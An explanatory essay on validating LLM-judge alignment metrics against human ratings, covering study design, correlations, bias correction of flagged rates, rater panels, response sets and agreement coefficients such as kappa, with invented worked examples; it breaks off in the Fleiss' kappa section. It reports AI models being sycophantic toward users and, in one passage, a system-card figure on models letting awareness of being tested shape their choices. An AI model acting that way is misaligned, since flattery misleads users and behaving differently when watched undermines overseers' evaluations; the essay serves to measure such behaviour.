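# Validating automated alignment metrics against human ratings: study design and statistical choices

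## What a validation study compares

An automated alignment metric is a computed score for how far an AI system's behaviour shows a property relevant to safety or trust, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), harmfulness or honesty. Some metrics apply fixed rules to the text. Many now rely on a judge, a language model that uses a scoring guide to give another model's output a numerical score. A validation study tests whether such scores predict human judgement. Researchers have people rate a sample of outputs, then measure how well those ratings match the metric's scores.

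Automated metrics are in demand mostly because audits produce more transcripts than people will read. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which announces a new version of its tool for automated behavioural audits, describes running each model through 362 simulated conversations and having three judges score every one, for 1,086 scorings per model. The announcement doesn't compare these scores with human ratings. Judge scores also appear in the documents that accompany new models. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for letting awareness of a test shape the model's choices. If a judge reads transcripts differently from a careful person, a percentage like that can be badly wrong without looking odd.

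Automated judges can be biased, which is one reason to check them against human ratings. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) lists biases that earlier research had found in judges: they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. A judge can also score consistently and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from a small language model, and two judges scored each response three times. Both judges' scores were closely consistent across runs, but their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.34 and 0.275. Another check is to compare judges with each other. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared its judge's alignment scores on 100 completions with those of a judge from a different developer. Agreement would suggest that the scores do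 not depend on one model's quirks, but this check is not enough because both models may have learnt the same mistake.

### The data

The data fit in a table. Each row is an item, the single thing that people rate, such as a reply or a whole transcript. One column holds the metric's score, another names the AI model that produced the item, and each rater has a column too. Here are four rows from an invented study of sycophancy, with five of its 30 raters:

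| Reply | Prompt | Model | Judge | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 7 | 6 | – | 8 | 4 | – | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 3 | – | 2 | 5 | – | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | C | 8 | 5 | 7 | – | – | 3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2 | A | 4 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |

Most rater cells are empty, because few studies can pay every rater to rate everything. Studies usually average the ratings in each row and compare the average with the judge's score. The people whose ratings are averaged form the panel, and the quality of the average depends on how well they rate.

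Individual ratings are also worth keeping because they show disagreement that the mean hides. Replies 3 and 6 have the same mean, but reply 3 received ratings of 5, 7 and 3, while the ratings for reply 6 are within two points of one another. The model column is needed to tell whether the judge separates sycophantic replies from honest ones or merely separates one model from another.

### Correlation, confidence intervals and p-values

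A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 there is no such relation, and at −1 one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman's does the same calculation on the scores' ranks, so only the order of the items matters. Neither changes if the judge adds two points to every score, so a high correlation doesn't show that the scores are at the right level.

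A confidence interval shows how much a result might have changed with a different sample. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act safely in risky situations, the judges' label matched the human one on 66 of 84 items, or 78.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.7% to 86.0%. The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

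A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some null hypothesis were true, most often that the true correlation is zero. Petrova and Burden report p < 0.001 for their judge's correlation with people, which rules out a judge whose scores are unrelated to human opinion, but hardly anyone suspected that. A small p-value also doesn't show that a judge is good, since with 300 independent items, a weak correlation of 0.15 already gives p below 0.01.

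### Four claims that a study may support

"The judge agrees with humans" can mean that it ranks individual items as people do, that it ranks AI models as people do, that it estimates the rate of bad behaviour correctly, or that it can replace a human rater. Each claim requires a different analysis of the table, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

To test whether the judge orders items as human raters do, researchers correlate its scores with the mean human ratings, using one data point per item. This item-level correlation requires many items that cover the range the metric will be used on, and enough ratings per item to make the mean reliable. It is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the judge to pick out transcripts worth reading.

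To validate a ranking of models, a study averages the metric's scores and the human ratings for each model, then correlates the two sets of averages. The sample size is then the number of models, however many replies were rated. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test separately from its item-level checks. The benchmark measures, among other things, whether an assistant's stored memories about a user make it sycophantic. Six annotators gave 150 ratings covering eight models, which the team used to estimate Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. These scores correlated at −0.88 with the judge's failure rates for sycophancy (negative because better models fail less). The result is encouraging, but it rests on eight data points, and the team warns that 150 ratings are too few to establish the size of the gaps between models.

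Rates work differently again, since they depend on a cut-off. Call a reply bad if people rate it above some threshold. The judge's sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Then, on average,

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Suppose both are 90% and 5% of replies are truly bad. The judge will flag 4.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly, for a reported rate of 14%, nearly three times the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend turning the equation round, a correction that dates from 1978:

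true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. The correction requires a set of items labeled by both humans and the judge, and its confidence interval must account for uncertainty in the sensitivity, the specificity and the share flagged.

PersistBench illustrates how little accuracy reveals about how well a judge estimates a failure rate. One annotator labelled 50 replies for sycophancy and 52 for leakage, in which memories from one area of life intrude on another. The judge disagreed with the annotator about pass or fail on 11 replies in each set, so its accuracy was almost the same, 78% and 79%. But the published precision and recall imply that the annotator marked 31 replies as failures for sycophancy and the judge 30, because the judge's errors nearly cancelled, while for leakage the annotator marked 20 (38%) and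 the judge 25 (48%). The cancelling on sycophancy depended on a sample in which most replies were bad, and the same judge would report far too much sycophancy in a model that seldom shows it.

Errors may also differ between the groups a study compares. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer with an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. On matched cases, the scorer put the difference between two prompts at 9.3 percentage points, while the reference labels put it at 2.3. Those labels came from another language model, so the result shows how uneven errors can distort a comparison, but not how people would have judged the cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says that researchers must justify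 applying a single correction to all the models they compare.

The most demanding claim is that the judge can replace human raters. Testing it requires separate ratings of the same material from several people, so that the judge's disagreement with them can be compared with their disagreement among themselves. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each annotator in turn and accepts it if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) puts the judge on a panel with human raters and tests whether agreement stays about as high as on an all-human panel.

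In practice, a judge can meet some of the four claims and fail others. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored how far AI-written research reports overstate their evidence, from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as material. Two of its authors and several AI judges scored 73 conclusions from three systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the systems in the same order as the first annotator, which would happen by chance one time in six. Its item-level Spearman correlation with that annotator was 0.51. But it gave exactly the same score on only 19% of the conclusions, and its averages for the three systems were 0.9 to 1.7 points too high. Its scores would almost certainly have overstated the share of conclusions at 3 or above. GPT-5, the judge the team adopted, matched the first annotator exactly on 56% of the conclusions, compared with 58%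 for the second annotator.

One remedy is to report a statistic for each purpose. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses rank correlation because its readers want to rank systems, and average absolute error to catch a judge that is uniformly too strict. It also uses chance-corrected agreement to compare pass/fail decisions, and the alternative annotator test to assess whether the judge can replace a human annotator.

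### The Bloom validation

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's open-source tool of the same name, which builds evaluations of a chosen behaviour in four automated stages. First, a model interprets a short description of what the researcher wants to measure. It then generates scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour. Next, a model runs these scenarios with the system under test, simulating the user and any tools. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The team published elicitation rates for 16 models on four behaviours, including encouraging users' delusions. They used three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behaviour, with Claude Opus 4.1 as judge.

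To make the judge trustworthy, the team read transcripts, noted where it went wrong and repeatedly revised its set-up. Once the set-up was final, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand. These covered 12 behaviours and many configurations, and the team selected them to represent the whole range of scores. Eleven judge models then scored the same 40 transcripts (an appendix gives the number as 12, perhaps counting the hand labels as a scorer).

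Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the hand labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. An accompanying chart from Anthropic shows lower correlations of 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap partly to having refined the prompts on the failures of the two highest-scoring models. The 0.86 is also the highest of 11 results on the same 40 transcripts, a sample small enough to leave real uncertainty in the estimate.

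The headline measure depends on a cut-off, so the team cared more about the two ends of the scale than about the whole ordering. They sorted scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) and compared Opus 4.1's bands with the human ones. Agreement was most consistent in the low and high bands. In the few cases where one rating was low and the other high, they found no systematic error and attributed the differences to factors such as heavy technical jargon and ambiguous borderline behaviour.

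This is decent evidence that Opus 4.1 orders a varied set of transcripts much as the labellers did. The evidence is weaker for any particular behaviour, because the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. The comparison by band is the right kind of check for an elicitation rate. But the sample was selected to cover the whole range, so it contains plenty of clear cases at the top. A well-behaved model produces mostly harmless transcripts, so a few false alarms can make up much of its reported rate.

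The post has no human ranking of the 16 models to compare with Bloom's. The closest substitutes are two automated comparisons. Bloom ranked four Claude models on self-preference in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. For nine of ten odd traits, it also gave clearly higher scores to models instructed to show the trait than to the same models without the instruction. A judge could pass both tests and still set the threshold in a different place than people would.

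The post also doesn't report how many people labelled the transcripts or how closely they agreed. If one person labelled all 40, 0.86 measures agreement with that person's reading. Without a measure of agreement between labellers, a reader can't tell whether 0.86 is close to the best any judge could do or well short of it.

Petrova and Burden, who adapted parts of Bloom for their own benchmark, report these details. Five people rated each of 50 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.73 by Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. The Spearman correlation between their mean rating and the score from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was 0.75. The human and judge scores fell in the same category (pass, borderline or fail) for 70% of scenarios. The correlation is lower than Bloom's, but the added details make it easier to interpret. The 70% may understate how well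 the judge agrees with people on more typical scenarios, because the researchers chose 30 of the 50 for being borderline.

A validation result applies only to the judge that was tested. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation of the tool, uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge in its sample commands. This newer model may well be better at the task, but the 0.86 is not evidence of how well it performs.

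### An invented study of sycophancy

Published studies seldom report everything an analysis needs, so the worked numbers from here on come from an invented study, as do the four rows in the table above. In it, a team wants to know whether a judge's sycophancy scores predict human ratings. The team writes 60 prompts that tempt a model to flatter the user or give in. In one, a user presents a weak business plan and mentions that investors love it. Five AI models answer every prompt, and the team keeps all 300 replies. The judge scores each reply from 1 (not at all sycophantic) to 10 (extremely sycophantic). Three raters from a pool of 30 score each reply on the same scale, which gives 900 ratings, an average of 30 per rater.

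In this invented study, the reliability of a single rater is 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between replies and 60% from rater noise. The judge's Spearman correlation with the mean of the three ratings is 0.60.

The 0.60 is hardly comparable with Bloom's 0.86. Bloom's transcripts were chosen from across the score range, while this team took replies as they came, and a narrower spread of items usually lowers a correlation. Noise in the ratings also lowers the 0.60, by an amount that depends on how many people rated each reply. The figure measures agreement only on the order of replies. The study has five data points for ranking models. To estimate a rate of sycophancy, the team still has to choose a threshold and decide whose view of sycophancy the 30 raters should represent.

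## Which human judgement the score should predict

In the invented study, the judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with the mean rating, and the team wants to conclude that the judge measures sycophancy. That is a claim of construct validity, that a score measures the property (the "construct") it is supposed to measure. Correlation with human ratings is only one kind of evidence for it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to judges, lists others, such as whether the score covers every relevant aspect of the property and whether it predicts what the property ought to predict.

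To get from the correlation to the conclusion, the team needs four premises:

- The panel can perceive sycophancy when it is there.
- The rating question asks about sycophancy, and raters understand it that way.
- The mean of three ratings represents what the panel thinks.
- The 300 replies resemble the ones on which the team will use the judge.

If any of these is false, the 0.60 may still be an accurate correlation, but with something other than sycophancy.

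### The panel

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of raters. It uses SummEval, a public set of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries, then correlated its scores with each group's average ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

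| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain the judge's low correlation with their ratings. Both panels' averages were reliable (0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, depending on the criterion, and 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd), so both would have passed a check for rater noise. A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation either, because the experts' averages predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did. Across six sizes of the same model, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between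 0.02 and 0.05.

So what were the crowdworkers rating? Narayanan's diagnostic is to ask where the variation in their ratings lies. Group the items in some way, by system for instance, and compute the share of variance between groups:

η² = Σ (items in group) × (group mean − overall mean)² / Σ (item's rating − overall mean)²

The numerator sums over groups and the denominator over items. Between 18% and 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings lay between systems. For the crowdworkers' ratings, that share was about 1%, which is what random shuffling would give. But 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings lay between articles, where shuffling would give about 6%. The crowdworkers were responding, quite consistently, to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Their average ratings were therefore useless for comparing systems, which is SummEval's purpose.

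This check needs no new ratings, since it uses those a study already has. With G groups and N items, the average share of variance between groups expected by chance is (G − 1)/(N − 1). In the invented study, that is 4/299, or 1.3%, for the five models and 59/299, or 20%, for the 60 prompts. A team that found 20% of the variance in its mean ratings between prompts would therefore have found no more than chance produces on average. A share near 1.3% for models would be a warning, although the five models might be equally sycophantic. A high share doesn't prove much either, because raters might be telling the models apart by length. Narayanan therefore calls the diagnostic necessary but not sufficient.

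The SummEval result comes from only one dataset, and Narayanan's audit of 13 such resources found no other that would allow the same item-by-item check. The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated twice and could see their colleagues' first-round scores the second time, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The panels are clearly not interchangeable, but the data can't show whether expertise caused the difference or whether the experts were right.

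An earlier study of translation comes closer to isolating the effect of the raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6. They rated ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some by machines and some by people. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine one. The crowdworkers ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. For English to German, the crowd's averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd one, but each average covers more than a thousand segments, so noise in single ratings is unlikely to have hidden gaps as large as those the professionals found.

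Freitag and colleagues also found that the choice of standard completely changed the ranking of automatic metrics. They compared the original ratings from a translation competition with a more detailed set in which professionals marked every error. With the detailed ratings, the metrics' average rank correlation with the human ordering of systems rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English to German, and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. Both the raters and the method were different, so the gain can't be credited to expertise alone.

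*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. For 11 of the papers, the models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowdworkers did. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two LLM judges agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance, but not on fluency.

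Agreement between judges and experts doesn't show that a study should always use experts, because it isn't evidence that the experts are right. If a team picked its panel for agreeing with the judge, the validation would be circular. For sycophancy, it isn't even clear who the experts are, but raters need to know enough to tell when praise is undeserved. Someone who thinks the weak business plan is good will read flattery as fair comment. The team could have a few people with business experience rate the replies to those prompts separately, and check whether the judge's correlation with human ratings depends on which group does the rating.

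### The rating question

People who receive sycophantic replies may be a poor panel for judging them, because they tend to like them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants on disputes between people. Participants who got sycophantic responses rated response quality about 9% higher than those who got non-sycophantic ones. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each participant one of four versions of the same assistant. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time when a simulated user pushed back, against 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Participants nevertheless found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

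Asking raters a question like "How good is this reply?" can produce ratings that rise with sycophancy. A team that used these ratings to measure honesty could reject a good automated judge for disagreeing with them.

Asking raters about sycophancy by name doesn't fully specify what they should judge, because researchers use the word for different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem. A reply can show one of these without the others. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told they didn't. A rater looking for agreement would give that reply a low score, and a rater looking for comforting untruths might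 give it a high one. If half the panel reads the question each way, the mean blends two properties, so the instructions have to specify which one to rate.

The question put to the judge may also be the wrong one. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to find false assertions in the output of a team of AI agents, but flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it. The error was also related to the treatment under study, which biased the comparison between conditions.

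#### One answer or every acceptable answer

Even when a question is clear, limiting raters to one answer loses information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

Suppose the invented study had asked of one reply, "Is this sycophantic?", and 60% of raters had said yes. At least two different states of opinion could produce that figure:

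| State of opinion | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Say "yes" if forced | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

In B, the raters who accept either answer split evenly when they have to pick. In general,

share saying yes = share accepting only yes + f × share accepting either,

where f is the chance that a rater who accepts both answers picks yes. One observed number can't determine the unknowns on the right. More raters would fix the 60% more precisely and still leave A and B equally possible. Guerdan and colleagues prove the general version: under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions settle which option to pick in every case. For a yes/no question,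 it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

This matters for validation because a judge may handle borderline cases differently from people. Suppose people's opinions are really as in B. One judge matches them exactly but always answers yes when either answer would do, so it answers yes 80% of the time. Another judge matches the opinions in A and answers yes 60% of the time. Measured against forced-choice ratings, the second judge looks perfect and the first looks too severe. But if the team wants to filter out every reply that at least 70% of people could reasonably call sycophantic, the first judge classifies this reply correctly and the second does not.

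Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, with eight commercial models as judges. They used each of many agreement measures to pick the best judge, then checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. Forced-choice measures that compared whole distributions of answers generally did better than those that compared a single majority label.

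However, the team inferred people's response sets from existing forced-choice ratings rather than collecting them, using a range of assumptions about how often a rater who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments show how badly selection can go wrong if those assumptions hold, but not how often it does. The evidence on the judges is firmer because the researchers asked the models for both forced choices and response sets. On one task, the probability that a model choosing the negative option would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

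The remedy requires fairly few extra ratings. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete data did. A ten-point scale has 1,023 possible response sets, so the sycophancy team would do better to take a subset of replies and ask raters for the lowest and highest scores they could defend for each.

#### The scale

The number of points on the scale seems to matter less than the wording. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. Unlike a correlation, this coefficient falls if one side scores higher overall. Raters could use fractions on every scale,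 so the differences come from the range rather than from how finely people could score.

Across six benchmarks with only 25 items each, agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale for four, the 0 to 10 scale for one and the 0 to 100 scale for one. Agreement varied far more between tasks than between scales. On the 0 to 5 scale, it ranged from 0.52 for open-ended answers to 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

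*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found a clearer effect for political leaning, where a measure of accuracy fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. However, the human labels had three categories, which favoured the three-point scale. These results suggest that a team should give raters and judge the same scale, with the same description of what the points mean, and should not assume that a result on one scale will carry over to another. They don't suggest abandoning a 1 to 10 scale.

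### Combining the ratings

Most studies reduce each item's ratings to one number. The mean uses every rating, the median ignores how extreme the outlying ratings are, and a majority vote keeps only the most common label. The choice hardly matters when raters mostly agree, but any of the three can misrepresent them when they are split.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports examiners' scores for Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested essays, one examiner gave scores between 1 and 2, while the other two gave scores between 6 and 8. The mean of such scores lies between 4.3 and 6, so an LLM judge that gave one of these essays a 5 would match the mean well without agreeing with any examiner. The median lies between 6 and 8 and does not reflect the dissenting score.

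The mean of yes/no ratings has a different problem, because it measures the share of raters who said yes, not the amount of the property. A mild insult that every rater recognises scores higher (100%) than a vicious coded insult that half of them miss (50%). *Change the Number, Change the Answer* suggests this may be why judges' toxicity scores correlated poorly with human labels.

The judge's scores may also need combining. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, sampled 20 scores per summary from Claude 3 Sonnet. On one criterion, the judge's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.49 using the median of its 20 scores and 0.60 using the mean. These figures are for summaries on which all three experts agreed, so the human mean and median were identical. The whole gain therefore came from how the researchers combined the judge's scores, probably because means produce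 fewer ties.

#### Items on which raters disagree

The main argument of Elangovan and colleagues concerns items where people are uncertain. They used a dataset in which five people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. Overall, agreement among the people was 0.70 and agreement between the judge's majority label and theirs was 0.72, so the judge looked as good as a person. The picture changed when the researchers split the items by how far people agreed:

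| Items | Agreement among people | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Most disputed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge's advantage comes from the disputed items, where random labels would also have an advantage. If two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, their agreement on that item is zero, but a random label always matches one of them. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that random labels could appear to beat human agreement when enough items were uncertain.

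*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by using a human rater as the judge. The data included 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings. The study treated one rating as the judge's and called a summary contested when the other two disagreed. On contested summaries, the human "judge" beat human agreement by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting items because two raters disagree lowers only the agreement between those two raters.

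The same reasoning applies to the unanimous items, where human agreement is 1.00 only because the researchers selected for it. A sixth person would not have matched the other five every time. The judge's 0.83 shows that it sometimes fails to reproduce the majority label even in clear cases, but not that it does worse than another person would. Splitting the items is still useful, as long as readers don't treat the gap between the two columns as a measure of how the judge compares with a person.

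An alternative is to skip the single number and compare distributions. Elangovan and colleagues sort items into bins by median human rating, then compare the spread of human ratings in each bin with the spread of the judge's:

binned divergence = Σ (share of items in bin) × JS(human ratings, judge's ratings)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The corresponding chart showed that one judge never gave a summary a score of 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of summaries. A correlation would miss this. But the measure pools all the items in a bin, so a judge could reproduce the spread of scores and still give its high scores to the wrong items. It therefore supplements item-level correlation but can't replace it.

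### Whether disagreement is error

Whether the mean is the right target depends partly on why raters differ. Averaging removes random errors if there is one correct score, but it also discards differences between defensible views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds both explanations of disagreement in the literature and does not assume either in advance.

The argument for treating disagreement between raters as error is strongest when the question has a factual answer. If a user insists that a correct sum is wrong and the model gives in, a rater who sees no sycophancy has missed it. The argument that disagreement is informative rests on properties that depend on taste or values, such as how warm praise can be before it becomes flattery. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses,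 in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the dispute into something a study can test. In the simplest version of their framework, a rating is a sum:

rating = item's true value + item's difficulty + rater's standing tendency + momentary noise

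An item's difficulty leads all raters to err on that item. A rater's standing tendency affects all of their ratings, while momentary noise, from tiredness or distraction, differs each time. An extended version of the model lets each rater have their own true value for an item, and comes with a diagnostic to show which version suits a task better. Separating a rater's settled views from lapses requires them to rate the same item more than once.

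The invented study has this problem because the 60% of variance it counts as rater noise covers everything raters don't share, including considered disagreement. The team could ask each rater to score a few replies again a week later. If raters reproduce their own scores but not one another's, adding more raters will make the mean steadier without bringing it closer to anyone's view. The judge's correlation with each camp's scores would then be worth reporting separately.

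The kind of disagreement between raters also matters. In DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot replies, Narayanan found that demographic groups differed in how bad a reply had to be before they called it unsafe, but not in which replies they flagged. Such disagreement has little effect on a ranking of replies, but it can greatly change the estimated rate of unsafe replies because each group would set a different cut-off.

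### The items

A judge that works on one collection of items may fail on another. Freitag and colleagues found that automatic metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with professionals' ordering of English-to-German machine translation systems. When the researchers added human translations, the correlation fell to 0.12. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, but the metrics did not pick them out. Validating the metrics on machine output alone would not have revealed this failure. A sycophancy judge could fail in the same way when a new model flatters in a style that older models didn't use.

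On some items, a judge can also agree with people fairly often without detecting the property at all, because surface features of the text help predict the labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only such features to predict labels in five public datasets. Given a pair of responses, they predicted 55% to 67% of the labels correctly, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbots. In another dataset, the designers had kept the preferred response from being the longer one, so choosing the shorter response was correct 59.7% of the time.

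Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims that may go beyond their evidence and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed how far the claim overreached, and people decided which edits were which. On average, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits, so they would have scored well on a test of consistency alone. But they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that affected overreach.

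The sycophancy team could do the same. The sycophantic replies among its 300 are probably also the warmest, so a judge that scored only warmth might still correlate fairly well with the raters. The team could write some replies that are friendly but tell the user the plan is weak, and others that are curt but give in, then have the raters and the judge score both kinds. If the judge's scores follow the tone while the raters' follow the substance, the 0.60 correlation depends on warmth and sycophancy occurring together, which may not happen in another model's replies.

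## Measuring agreement between raters

A judge's correlation with a panel is hard to interpret unless the study also shows how well the panel's members agree with one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. Two raters who choose between two labels by tossing coins will agree on half the items on average.

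Most other coefficients try to remove that kind of agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the form that many of them share:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. These coefficients differ in how they calculate expected agreement, which can't be observed directly and so has to come from a model of how raters would have labelled the items if they had no real agreement about them. The choice of model can change the coefficient a great deal.

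### Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. Its expected agreement uses each rater's own label frequencies:

expected agreement = Σ (rater A's share of the label) × (rater B's share of the label)

Suppose that the team in the invented study runs a pilot, also invented, in which two raters sort the same 20 replies by how sycophantic they are:

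| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A: medium | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A: high | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 14 of 20 replies, or 70%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.55.

All six disagreements here are between neighbouring categories. Now suppose that the totals stay the same but all six are between low and high. Kappa is still 0.55, although these two raters clearly have different ideas of sycophancy. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving each disagreement a cost:

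weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two labels with linear weights, and the square of that number with quadratic weights. In the table, the average quadratic penalty is 6/20 = 0.30, and the penalty expected from the totals is 1.38, so weighted kappa is 0.78. If all six disagreements were between low and high, the average penalty would be 1.20 and weighted kappa would be 0.13. Linear weights give 0.67 and 0.33 for the same two cases. Because the choice of weights can change kappa this much, a team should choose them before seeing the ratings and report which it used.

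Both coefficients use only items that both people rated, so they are a poor fit for the main invented study, where any two of the 30 raters have only about two replies in common.

### Many raters and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters. It uses the share of matching pairs for observed agreement, and pools everyone's labels for expected agreement:

expected agreement = Σ (label's share of all ratings)²

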